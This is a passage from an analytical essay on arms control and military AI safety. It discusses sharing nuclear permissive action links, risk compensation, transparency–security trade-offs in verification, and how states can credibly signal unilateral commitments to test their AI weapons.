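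Four cases that all involve sharing by the United States can't settle the matter. Ding's explanation accounts for the contrast between the Soviet Union in 1962 and China later better than friendly relations do, and it fits the Pakistani case about as well as the legal explanation does. The relative strength of the two sides may also have mattered, since China had more to learn than Russia. Hecker argued strongly for cooperation, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account of Washington's decisions is unflattering to his own side.

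Refusing to share also had drawbacks. In his 1994 white paper, Hecker suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, in which case the American refusal had not kept China from getting them. When the programme ended, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapon laboratories. In 1999, a panel advising the director of central intelligence found that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, but warned against ending scientific contacts because of their possible value for safety and for control over weapons. In July 2026, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, held unofficial talks on nuclear security near Beijing with Chinese partners. NTI (2026) noted that rivalry had derailed the official talks.

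### Whether better locks make states bolder

American policymakers had another reason, unrelated to secrecy, to withhold PALs from Pakistan. They feared that better control over launch would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to ready, raising the overall danger. This is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because a safety device has made each risk smaller, as when a driver goes faster because the car has seat belts.

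If a safety improvement leads a state to take more risks, the added danger can cancel the improvement only if it is large. A lock that halves the chance of an accident still lowers the total danger unless the state takes at least twice as many risks. But a state often chooses between only two levels of readiness, and then a small improvement can lead it to choose the higher one.

Suppose a state values having its weapons ready at 5 units and the damage from an accident at 100. If it thinks assembled weapons have an 8% chance of an accident each year, the expected damage is 8 units, so it keeps its warheads apart from its missiles. A lock that cuts the chance to 4% lowers the expected damage to 4 units, so the state assembles its weapons, and the annual chance of an accident rises from almost nothing to 4%. A lock that cut the chance to 0.1% would also lead the state to assemble them, but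 the risk would rise only to 0.1%.

A rival raises the risk of an accident. Suppose a second state, with no locks, also values readiness at 5 while the first state's weapons are unassembled, but at 9 once they are assembled and could strike without warning. When the first state fits its mediocre locks and assembles its weapons, the second assembles its own unlocked ones, because readiness is now worth more to it than the expected loss of 8 from accidents. The chance that at least one state has an accident is then about 12% a year. If the first state shares its lock, this falls to about 8%. Neither state should have wanted the mediocre lock, but once one has it, sharing it makes both safer.

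Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a formal model of states racing to develop a risky technology. In such a race, a safety improvement can raise the total risk if competitors respond by taking more chances. Whether it raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how strongly they respond, and nobody has measured that for nuclear locks or for military AI.

RAND applies the objection to AI when discussing whether Americans should help make Chinese systems safer. Sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army that finds its AI more controllable will probably use it for more important tasks. This could make China a stronger competitor, or lead it to put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into weapons where a fault might start a crisis. The effects of accidents might also spread beyond China's borders.

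*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, makes a more extreme argument using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail and keeps growing more powerful, a safety measure that only delays the failure makes it worse. The argument is valid, but it depends on failure being certain. An army that tests a targeting system and repairs a fault prevents the failures that fault would have caused, rather than only delaying them.

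There are good replies to the objection over PALs, too. Fear of a surprise attack probably affects readiness more than confidence in locks does. A government that expects its enemy to destroy its weapons on the ground will assemble them anyway, and then a lock can only help. A state can also choose safeguards that don't make bolder conduct easier. Guards and inventories protect weapons in storage, whereas a PAL makes it safer to take them out. The United States gave Pakistan help of the first kind and withheld the second, which is what a government worried about risk compensation would do. (A government worried about exposing its own designs would have done the same, so the record can't show which fear mattered more.)

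Withholding information may achieve little. RAND concedes that skilled Chinese researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American researchers know, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a stronger reason to protect techniques that improve AI than to hide a rule about who may order a strike, because the rule doesn't become more valuable when progress speeds up.

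Risk compensation is less of a problem for a state that only announces its own commitment. Hearing about another army's testing doesn't make a rival's own AI safer, so it gives the rival little reason to take more risks with it. The announcing state might use its AI more boldly after testing it, but it would have done the testing even without announcing it.

### Reviews announced without their findings

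A state can tell rivals that it checks its nuclear safeguards without revealing how they work. *Guarding the unthinkable*, a European Leadership Network brief (Berghofer, 2025), discusses *fail-safe* measures, which are meant to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States is known to have comprehensively reviewed such measures, and it has done so twice.

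An independent commission conducted the first review between 1990 and 1992. It had to judge whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order promptly and reliably. Congress heard the results in a classified briefing. The secrecy is easy to defend, because a fault in the safeguards against unauthorised use would interest a terrorist, and a fault in the system for carrying out orders would interest an enemy planning a first strike.

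In the late 1990s the US Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines, a change Berghofer connects to the review. News of the devices implied that the missiles had previously lacked them, but by then the navy had fixed the problem. A ministry that finds a fault in its drones' stop control could likewise wait to tell its rival until it has repaired every drone.

Congress ordered the second review in the 2022 defence act because of new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The Biden administration completed it shortly before leaving office. As of October 2025, according to Berghofer, the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review and had probably not briefed Congress. A rival could learn from the public record that the United States had checked its safeguards, why it had done so, and that the reviewers were partly independent,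 but not whether they had found any problems or whether anyone had fixed them.

France discloses more of its procedure than Britain does. Its defence code sets out a system called *contrôle gouvernemental*, which assigns responsibilities and separates the chain that secures the weapons from the one that would carry out an order to use them. Berghofer considers this a good example of openness that compromises no national secrets. Britain has no single document of this kind, and a British group that audits weaknesses in the deterrent works largely out of public view. Since France has published its outline apparently without harm, Britain would have trouble arguing that any such outline is dangerous.

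For its targeting rule, the invented state could do the same by announcing that a panel with security clearances inspects the stop control every two years. This would not reveal the control's failure rate to a rival, but it also would not show that the panel inspects well. A panel that reports only to the minister who ordered the system may be reluctant to find faults.

### Which AI safeguards resemble an early lock

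Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of working with a rival in four areas of technical AI safety. They worry that joint work could improve dangerous AI for everyone or help the rival catch up. It could also expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides build. They find that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify agreements may suit rivals best. They did not study the benefits, so an area they consider safe may still not be worth the effort.

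RAND is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical matters may be safer. It would prefer that the two countries discuss how to manage risk, define the "red lines" at which an AI system's behaviour calls for greater concern, and compare their experience with incident reports. Americans might learn more than they share in such talks, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting when RAND was writing. RAND adds that even these topics could have the seat-belt effect.

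Ding's distinction between simple and complex devices helps here, but it also matters whether a safety idea improves the system itself. The idea of an early PAL was easy to explain and did nothing to increase a bomb's power, whereas some AI safety ideas are just as easy to explain and do make the AI better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a system's answers, and training makes the system more likely to give answers of the kind they rated highly. The method can make an AI more useful to an army as well as more polite. RAND points out that research into the inner workings of AI models, done mainly to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.

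Before explaining a safeguard to a rival, a ministry should ask whether the explanation would reveal the system around it and whether the idea would improve the rival's weapons.

| AI safeguard | Does explaining it expose the system? | Could it improve the rival's weapons? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person may order a nuclear launch | No | No | Early PAL |
| A switch in an armed drone's firing circuit that a person must close | Very little | Hardly | Early PAL |
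| Outline of who approves a test and who can stop a system | Little | A little, by making testing better organised | Early PAL |
| Training from human ratings | Not as a general method, but yes for a particular system | Yes | Early PAL in simplicity, but riskier to share |
| Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Yes, if they include the tasks | Yes, because the tasks can also train a model | Late PAL |
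| A tool that reads the inner workings of a targeting model | Yes | Possibly | Late PAL |
| A stop control that still works when an enemy jams a drone swarm | Yes | Yes | Late PAL |

The drone switch is nearly the same device as an early PAL. It sits between the software and the weapon, so its designer can describe it without revealing how the drone finds a target. A rival's engineers could build their own from a sketch and would not have to trust a foreign part. As with early PALs, a crew that found the switch a nuisance could wire around it.

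The swarm's stop control is very different because engineers couldn't explain its design without describing the swarm's radio links and its behaviour under attack. They have to decide which drone receives the stop order, how it passes the order on, and what the others do if they hear nothing. A rival could use the explanation to build a more reliable swarm or to jam this one.

A safeguard can change from one type to the other as it develops. In 1962 an American could explain a PAL in a sentence, but a few decades later he would also have had to explain the warhead. AI safeguards will probably change in the same way as engineers build them into the systems they control. A ministry that plans to tell a rival how its stop control works will find this easiest while the control is still a separate part, and it can keep describing that simple version after its engineers have adopted a better one.

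## Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

A ministry that explains to a rival how its stop control works has not shown that its drones carry one. The rival could check by opening up a drone, but it would also see everything else inside. Disarmament negotiators struggled with this problem long before drones existed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains the problem with a mathematical model and tests the model on cases from the 1920s to the Iraq War.

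Two states in an arms race spend heavily and often end up no stronger relative to each other, so both would gain from an agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of such agreements, can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere they liked. A full explanation must also account for why states refuse such inspections.

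### Two states and a bargain

In the model, state B may arm and state A watches it. The two disagree over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either takes a costly step against B (an attack or an arms build-up of its own) or offers B a share of what they dispute. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. If an attempt fails, B can try again in the next period. If one succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new weapons in bargaining.

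While state B is closed, state A depends on spies, intercepted signals and satellites. If B lets inspectors in, A is more likely to detect an attempt to cheat, but A's prospects in a conflict may also improve, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also notice how a base is guarded. In a 1951 estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in an online appendix, the CIA expected inspectors to pick up "collateral" information about the quality of weapons, standards of training and economic conditions. *Collateral information* is whatever monitoring reveals beyond whether a state is keeping its commitment.

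In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A gives B a larger share than it otherwise would. If A catches B cheating, it takes the extra share away. B keeps its promise, and a deal is possible, if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a unit of benefit next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
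| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt | To be found |
| S | What the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict | 1 |
| k | What one attempt costs B | 0.1 |
| W − V | B's gain from cheating: its prospects once armed (W) minus its prospects if A catches and punishes it (V) | 3 or 0.5 |

The right side is what B can expect to gain from cheating. It is the gain times the chance that the attempt works, discounted because the gain comes a period later, minus the cost. The left side is what B can expect to lose. S is the most that A could add to B's share without leaving itself worse off than with no deal. B loses S if the attempt succeeds, since A then knows, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

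The values in the table are invented, and S stays fixed for simplicity, although it depends on the other quantities in the full model. If B's gain from cheating is 3, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.44. The left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so A must have at least a 36% chance of detecting an attempt.

Coe and Vaynman call this floor the transparency requirement. It is well below certainty because B is better off with the deal and doesn't want to risk losing it. If A's satellites and spies already reach 36%, the two states can make a deal without inspections.

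Now suppose they reach only 20%, and inspections would raise this to 50%. With δ at 0.9, everything in dispute is worth 10 units over time. A conflict now would leave A with 7 units and B with 2, and destroy the remaining one. B could also throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which would give it a one-in-five chance of 5 units and a four-in-five chance of 2. After the cost of arming, B would get about 2.5 units on average. The deal therefore has to leave B with at least 2.5 units, so A can have no more than 7.5.

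The security requirement is a ceiling on how much the inspectors can learn. If they learn so much that A could expect more than 7.5 units from a conflict, A would rather attack than keep the deal. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections.

If inspections raise A's prospects only from 7 to 7.2, and lower B's by the same amount, the deal is still possible. The floor rises to about 41%, because a stronger A has less reason to make concessions to B to keep the peace, but inspections at 50% still exceed it. If the same inspections raised A's prospects to 8, no deal would be possible. The transparency–security trade-off is severe when no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

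If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. A could watch B closely enough to spot any cheating at once, which would leave A no worse off than if there had never been a deal. So distrust alone doesn't prevent arms control in the model. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman reach similar results when both states can arm and monitor each other, except that a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

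### A state that would comply anyway

If B's gain from cheating is 0.5, the right side of the condition is −0.1 + 0.09, or −0.01. The left side can't be negative, so the condition holds even if A has no chance of detecting anything. With these values, B is tempted to cheat only when the gain exceeds about 0.56.

This second case is the unilateral commitment. Coe and Vaynman set it aside as "uninteresting" because a state that would not arm anyway needs no deal to stop it. With no arms race to avoid, S should also be zero, and the condition would still hold.

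For a safety rule, "arming" means breaking the rule, for example by fielding a targeting system that has not passed its test. The gain is whatever advantage the army gets from having the system early. The net loss is mostly the accidents and battlefield failures the test would have prevented, minus the money and time saved by skipping it. A state adopts the rule unilaterally when it thinks this loss outweighs the gain.

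This problem doesn't arise in the model because it assumes that A knows B's incentives. Everything except B's secret attempts to arm is common knowledge, so A can see that the gain is 0.5 and has no reason to worry. A real rival can't see this number. If it thinks the gain might be 3, it will want a 36% chance of catching B, even though B would comply without monitoring.

B would then be exposing its forces only to correct a mistake in A's estimate. This may still be worthwhile, because a suspicious A could rush its own systems into service or build more weapons. But if inspections would expose a great deal and A's suspicion would do little harm, B does better to follow the testing rule but refuse inspections.

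B's incentives can also change. Fielding an untested system might be worth 0.5 in peacetime and 3 in a war that B is losing. A rival that correctly judges B's incentives today may therefore still want a way to check later. (B might also be able to show its incentives by its conduct, without letting anyone in.)

### Why Iraq kept inspectors out

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains. Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes in full and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary, and the Council made lifting sanctions conditional on Iraq's disarmament.

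American investigators who went into Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Yet Iraq had gone on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that these inspections endangered Saddam Hussein himself. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam.

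Saddam had good reason to worry about what inspectors might pass on. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior officials in Washington took Saddam Hussein's refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing them, and Coe and Vaynman write that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden things so well before that no one was reassured when nothing was found.

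Some analysts have argued instead that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this. He may also have decided that the sanctions would stay whatever he did, which would have given him little reason to cooperate even with harmless inspections. This possibility is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's explanation.

Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so its restraint was not a unilateral commitment. The United States was right to worry about Iraq's future actions, even though it was wrong about what Iraq had. Still, the episode shows that a state can refuse inspection without breaking the rule. Using UN inspectors instead of American ones did not keep Iraq's secrets safe either, because American spies could join the UN teams.

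### Warships, silos and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any serious cheating without sending inspectors. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, and conscription gave a country a ready supply of soldiers, so only inspections could have checked limits on air forces and armies.

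The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War and thought the inspections had worked. But Britain refused to accept such inspections itself because it was hiding weakness. Some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", especially to France, which was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state may therefore need to keep secrets from its allies as well as its rivals.

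In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately didn't want inspections of their own factories either. In 1972 the two countries agreed on limits without inspections in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which had become good enough to monitor compliance. Satellites could see silos but not the missiles inside, so SALT I limited silos and submarines and did not count the missiles themselves.

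Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the separation of military missiles from space rockets mattered more. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets still flew from large, well-known launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. Both changes probably helped. The Soviet Union was also behind in numbers in 1964, which gave it another reason to refuse a freeze.

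The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are the best evidence that changing the method of inspection can rescue a deal. These missiles travelled on trucks, often at night, and satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and worried that they could enter factories that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

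In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides settled on narrower inspections, including permanent monitoring of the gates of one missile factory in each country. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured each missile's second stage through its container, to tell the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25, which was made in the same Soviet factory. Soviet officials still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

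When the Politburo discussed inspections of forces in Europe in August 1986, General Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to think that the army's secrecy did more to protect generals from embarrassment than the country from attack. When officials say that publishing a failure rate would help the enemy, their minister should ask whether it would mainly embarrass them.

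The cases fit the model well, but the fit may be misleading because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials believed. Leaders who want a treaty, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1987, may persuade themselves that inspections are harmless. The X-ray scanner is stronger evidence than officials' change of opinion, because it reduced what inspectors could learn. A state's demands for inspection are also poor evidence of what it would accept. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would have found unsafe, because they expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

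Inspections of the two largest nuclear arsenals have lapsed. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) calls the treaty the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

### Two tests for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose two tests of how hard a technology will be to control. The first, *distinguishability*, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they look alike, monitoring has to be closer. The second, *integration*, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector who comes to see one use will learn about many others. In Coe and Vaynman's model, distinguishability mostly determines the least monitoring that can verify compliance, and integration mostly determines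 the most that a state can accept without exposing too much.

They applied the tests to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits agreed, at first without inspections | Warships: limits agreed, with monitoring from outside |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no limits agreed |

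Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons ended up there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with one to wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Close inspection might have shown what the spacecraft were for. But by then satellites guided American forces and served much of the economy, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures involved could create an unacceptable risk. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

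They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. The software that finds tanks in an image may differ little from software that finds cracks in a bridge, so an outsider would need access to its inner workings to know its purpose. Armed forces and companies are also putting AI into almost everything, so this access could expose much else. This is a forecast, because AI is not on their list of 24 technologies, which leaves out anything that only improves other weapons or serves as a part of them.

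The tests also need some adjustment for a safety rule. A rival that wants to check the invented state's targeting rule already knows that the system is military. It needs to tell a tested system from an untested one, which is harder because the two can have identical code and differ only in that somebody ran 2,000 trials on one of them.

Integration, the second test, is also a less reliable guide here. Checking that no AI takes part in nuclear launch decisions would mean examining the command network itself, which is among the last things any government would show a rival. That inspection would be damaging even if it revealed nothing about other systems, yet the test would rate launch systems as fairly safe to inspect because they have very few uses. The test works better for civilian nuclear plants, where states accept inspectors partly because inspecting an enrichment plant reveals little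 about the rest of a country's forces.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities. The invented state, for example, would promise to keep its patrol aircraft away from the border. But a rival would find out about a breach only after it had happened. Behaviour is also weak evidence of testing, because a drone that has flown safely for a year may have passed every test or may have been lucky.

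### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that only some new technologies reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. Satellites and other sensors that work from outside a country's borders make agreements easier because they raise the chance of detecting violations without requiring access to the country's facilities. Tools that help a state hide things make agreements harder, since the other side then needs closer inspections.

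Cooperative tools help only if the watching state can prove what the tools collect, a property the article calls *demonstrable control*. A camera with a fixed, low resolution partly has this property. But the watching state may have to show its rival how a sensor works to prove that the sensor collects only the agreed data, which can expose the watching state's secrets too.

Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI makes this problem self-reinforcing, because software that is better at detecting cheating is also better at spying. The monitored state can't easily tell how much a rival's software will extract, so it assumes the worst and provides less data. The monitoring state then becomes less certain that the other is complying and asks for more access, which adds to the monitored state's fear of spying.

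The earlier example, with more invented numbers, shows this. Suppose the records B hands over give A a 30% chance of catching it and raise A's prospects in a conflict to 7.2 units. The floor is then 41%, so A is not satisfied. New software lets A learn more from the same records. Its chance of catching B rises to 60%, which is enough, but its prospects in a conflict rise to 7.7, above the ceiling of 7.5. B then withholds some of the records. A's prospects fall to 7.4, but its chance of catching B falls to 40%, below the 46% it now needs, so A asks for more. Neither state has acted unreasonably, but the better software has not made a deal possible.

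Politics can also raise the minimum a state must reveal to prove compliance. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than a technical requirement. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state might muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, and opponents could always choose the most alarming assumptions. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

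Daley expects a similar contest over AI. Opponents could treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify an agreement, and each new demand for certainty would mean more intrusive monitoring. His argument persuasively describes how talks could fail, but it rests on reasoning and nuclear history. No one has measured what better software adds to detection compared with spying, and their relative contributions may differ between agreements.

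### From training runs to safety rules

Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Safety rules differ from this in several ways, some of which make compliance harder to prove.

Outsiders can see some signs of a large training run but none of a skipped safety test, so a rival would have to rely almost entirely on records the state provides. False alarms would also be common, because a drone that strays over a border looks the same whether it passed every test or skipped them. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but they note that these would make a deal harder to keep, since a state might be punished despite complying.

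In Daley's case, engineers can try to separate the amount of computing from the methods that a laboratory wants to hide, but they can't separate safety from performance in a targeting system's test results, because its error rate measures both. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* treats this kind of trade-off as impossible for any tool to remove. Some rules avoid this trade-off, such as a requirement for a hand-operated switch in a drone's firing circuit, because the proof concerns only the wiring.

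A state has less incentive to break its own safety rule, which may mostly endanger its own troops, than to hide a training run, which might give it a lead over its rival. A rival that understands this can accept much weaker evidence than it would demand under a treaty.

Daley's cycle also does less damage when the commitment is unilateral. If the United States and China can't agree on access, they have no agreement, and both can train whatever they like in secret. But if the invented state refuses to show its test logs, it goes on testing, so its rival is less reassured, but the refusal doesn't make it less safe.

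A state that voluntarily gives a rival access can find it hard to withdraw. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that accepts monitoring under a deal and then ends it is openly breaking the deal, and the other side punishes it at once. A ministry that invites a rival's officers to its trials out of goodwill isn't bound by a deal. But if they come three years running, and the ministry cancels the fourth visit because the new system is more secret than the old one, the rival will probably suspect that the new system failed its test or never took it. Before first inviting the officers, the ministry should decide whether it could also let them watch trials of the systems it plans to build next.

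## Whether rivals believe commitments made unilaterally

A state can publish its targeting rule without letting foreign officers watch its trials, but a rival has no obvious reason to believe the state will follow it. A state that means to follow the rule would publish it, but so might one that doesn't, because publishing is easy and could persuade the rival to relax. If both would publish the rule, the rival can't tell from reading it whether the state means to follow it.

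Uninformative wording helped when the state wanted to hide a drone swarm, but here the state wants to reveal its intentions. It needs a signal that it would be equally likely to send whatever weapons it had, and much less likely to send if it did not intend to keep its commitments.

### When a promise separates the careful from the careless

A *costly signal* shows a state's intent because a state without that intent would find it too costly to send. Suppose being believed is worth 5 units to any state, perhaps because a reassured rival stops rushing its own AI into service. If the signal costs a careful state 2 units and a careless one 8, the careful state gains 3 by sending it and the careless state would lose 3. Only the careful state sends it, so the rival can tell them apart. This works only if being believed is worth more than the signal costs a careful state and less than it costs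 a careless one.

The signal stops working if being believed is worth too much. If it were worth 9, the careless state would give up the 8 as well. Patell and Guest prove a result of this kind for a state that may soon gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to avoid a preventive attack in the meantime. In their basic model, no fixed sacrifice distinguishes a restrained state from an aggressive one. The aggressive state always makes the sacrifice, since peace now leaves it free to dominate later. The stakes of a testing rule are much lower, so a signal about testing has a better chance of working.

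The careful state's loss can be zero instead of 2. Suppose the invented state's parliament writes the targeting rule into law. A careful state would lose nothing, because its army would have tested its systems anyway. A careless state that passed the same law could either obey it, losing 8 because its weapons would arrive late, or break it in secret. Suppose that if the breach came out, the state would lose 20 through resignations, prosecutions and reduced trust abroad.

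With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss from cheating is only 2 units, so the careless state still gains by passing the law and breaking it. Once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%, the expected loss is greater than the 5 units the state gains from being believed, and it does better not to pass the law. A commitment can therefore inform a rival even when a sincere state loses nothing by making it, provided that it would constrain an insincere one.

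A binding promise can sometimes work without revealing what kind of state made it. If being believed were worth 10 and the chance of exposure were 50%, the careless state would pass the law and obey it, because it would lose less by obeying (8) than by cheating (10). The rival couldn't tell which kind of state it faced, but either kind would be testing its weapons. Patell and Guest's model allows the same outcome when the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain.

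In practice, even a careful state usually gives up something when it commits itself by law, because a war might make it want to field a system earlier than the law allows. Brundage warns in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a decisive signal may require a state to restrict itself more than it can accept. An emergency waiver makes the commitment less restrictive, but a careless state could use the same waiver to avoid its commitment. The United States compromises by allowing waivers but requiring notice to Congress, which makes their use harder to hide.

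### Where the cost comes from

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can *tie their hands*, so that they suffer politically at home if they later fail to follow through, or *sink costs* by spending money up front, as when a government mobilises troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the first idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state could make its commitments more credible by removing its own options.

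Slantchev argues that a single military move can both use up money and make it harder for a state to back down later. The same holds for an AI test centre, because the state spends money to build it and its staff may then object loudly when a minister tries to skip a test.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They add two further kinds of cost. *Installment costs* come later and the state cannot avoid them, as with a long-running programme for verifying AI systems. A state incurs *reducible costs* at the start but can recover them through its later conduct, for example when it invests in AI models whose workings people can understand.

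CSET classes spending on test facilities as a sunk cost, but for a unilateral commitment it may be closer to a reducible cost. Suppose a test range costs 8 units. A state that uses the range recovers 6 units because its weapons fail less often, so its net cost is 2, while a state that builds the range only for show bears the full 8. These are the costs in the first example, and they arise without any penalty for lying.

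| What the state does | Why a careless state pays more | What a rival learns about its forces | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the rule into law | It must field its weapons late or break its own law | Only what the rule's wording implies | The legislature can repeal it |
| Funds test ranges and staff | It gets no better weapons from a range it doesn't use | The rough size and pace of testing | A range can stand idle |
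| Trains officers to refuse untested systems | Its own officers may disobey it | Very little | Nobody knows what they would do in a war |
| Announces the rule in public | A breach would embarrass it | Almost nothing beyond the rule | Voters may not care |

Law is probably the best of the four for a state with secrets, because a rival can read a statute without seeing any drones. The rival can also see a repeal coming, whereas a minister can change an internal instruction overnight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to set a statutory minimum of human involvement in lethal force. The group bases its argument on the risks of operating autonomous weapons. Such a law would also inform foreign governments, but only if American courts, auditors or legislators could find out about a breach.

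A more unusual way for a state to make its commitment believable is to give officers legal grounds to refuse orders that would break it. For example, military law could make it an offence to use an untested targeting system. A careful government loses nothing by passing such a law, since it doesn't plan to give those orders, whereas a careless one would be training its own army to obstruct it. The signal is weakest in states where officers rarely refuse orders.

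Public promises are credible only if someone will object when a leader breaks them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it, though they also cite a survey experiment in which public disapproval helped make such assurances credible. A testing rule may be more credible than most promises to rivals, because an untested weapon could harm the voters' own soldiers first.

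Contradictory signals can make a unilateral commitment less believable, and CSET warns that a government's messages may contradict one another. Published US policies call for careful testing, while the secretary of war, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for AI adoption at "wartime speed". A Chinese analyst has to decide which of these reflects what the US military does. The analyst also has to consider the next administration, because a signal may describe today's leaders accurately but reveal little about their successors. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem.

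Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for people who report false claims, including claims about human control of lethal decisions, to make exposure more likely. In the example above, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% would be enough to change the careless state's choice. He acknowledges that informants would face serious risks, especially in armed forces. A protected channel for reporting to the state's own auditors would be safer for them than any channel abroad and would still make cheating riskier, though a rival would have to believe that the auditors were independent.

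### Osgood's small steps

Brundage also suggests that states share information a little at a time, each responding to the other, as trust grows. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed such a plan for the Cold War, called *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction* (GRIT), in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

Under GRIT, a state announces that it intends to reduce tension and then takes a series of small unilateral steps. It describes each step in advance, invites the rival to reciprocate, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival responds. The steps should be easy to observe, and none should weaken the state's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the rival exploits a step, the state responds firmly to that act and then resumes the series. A sincere state can keep these small promises with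 little difficulty, while an insincere one has to behave well for months before it can benefit from the deception.

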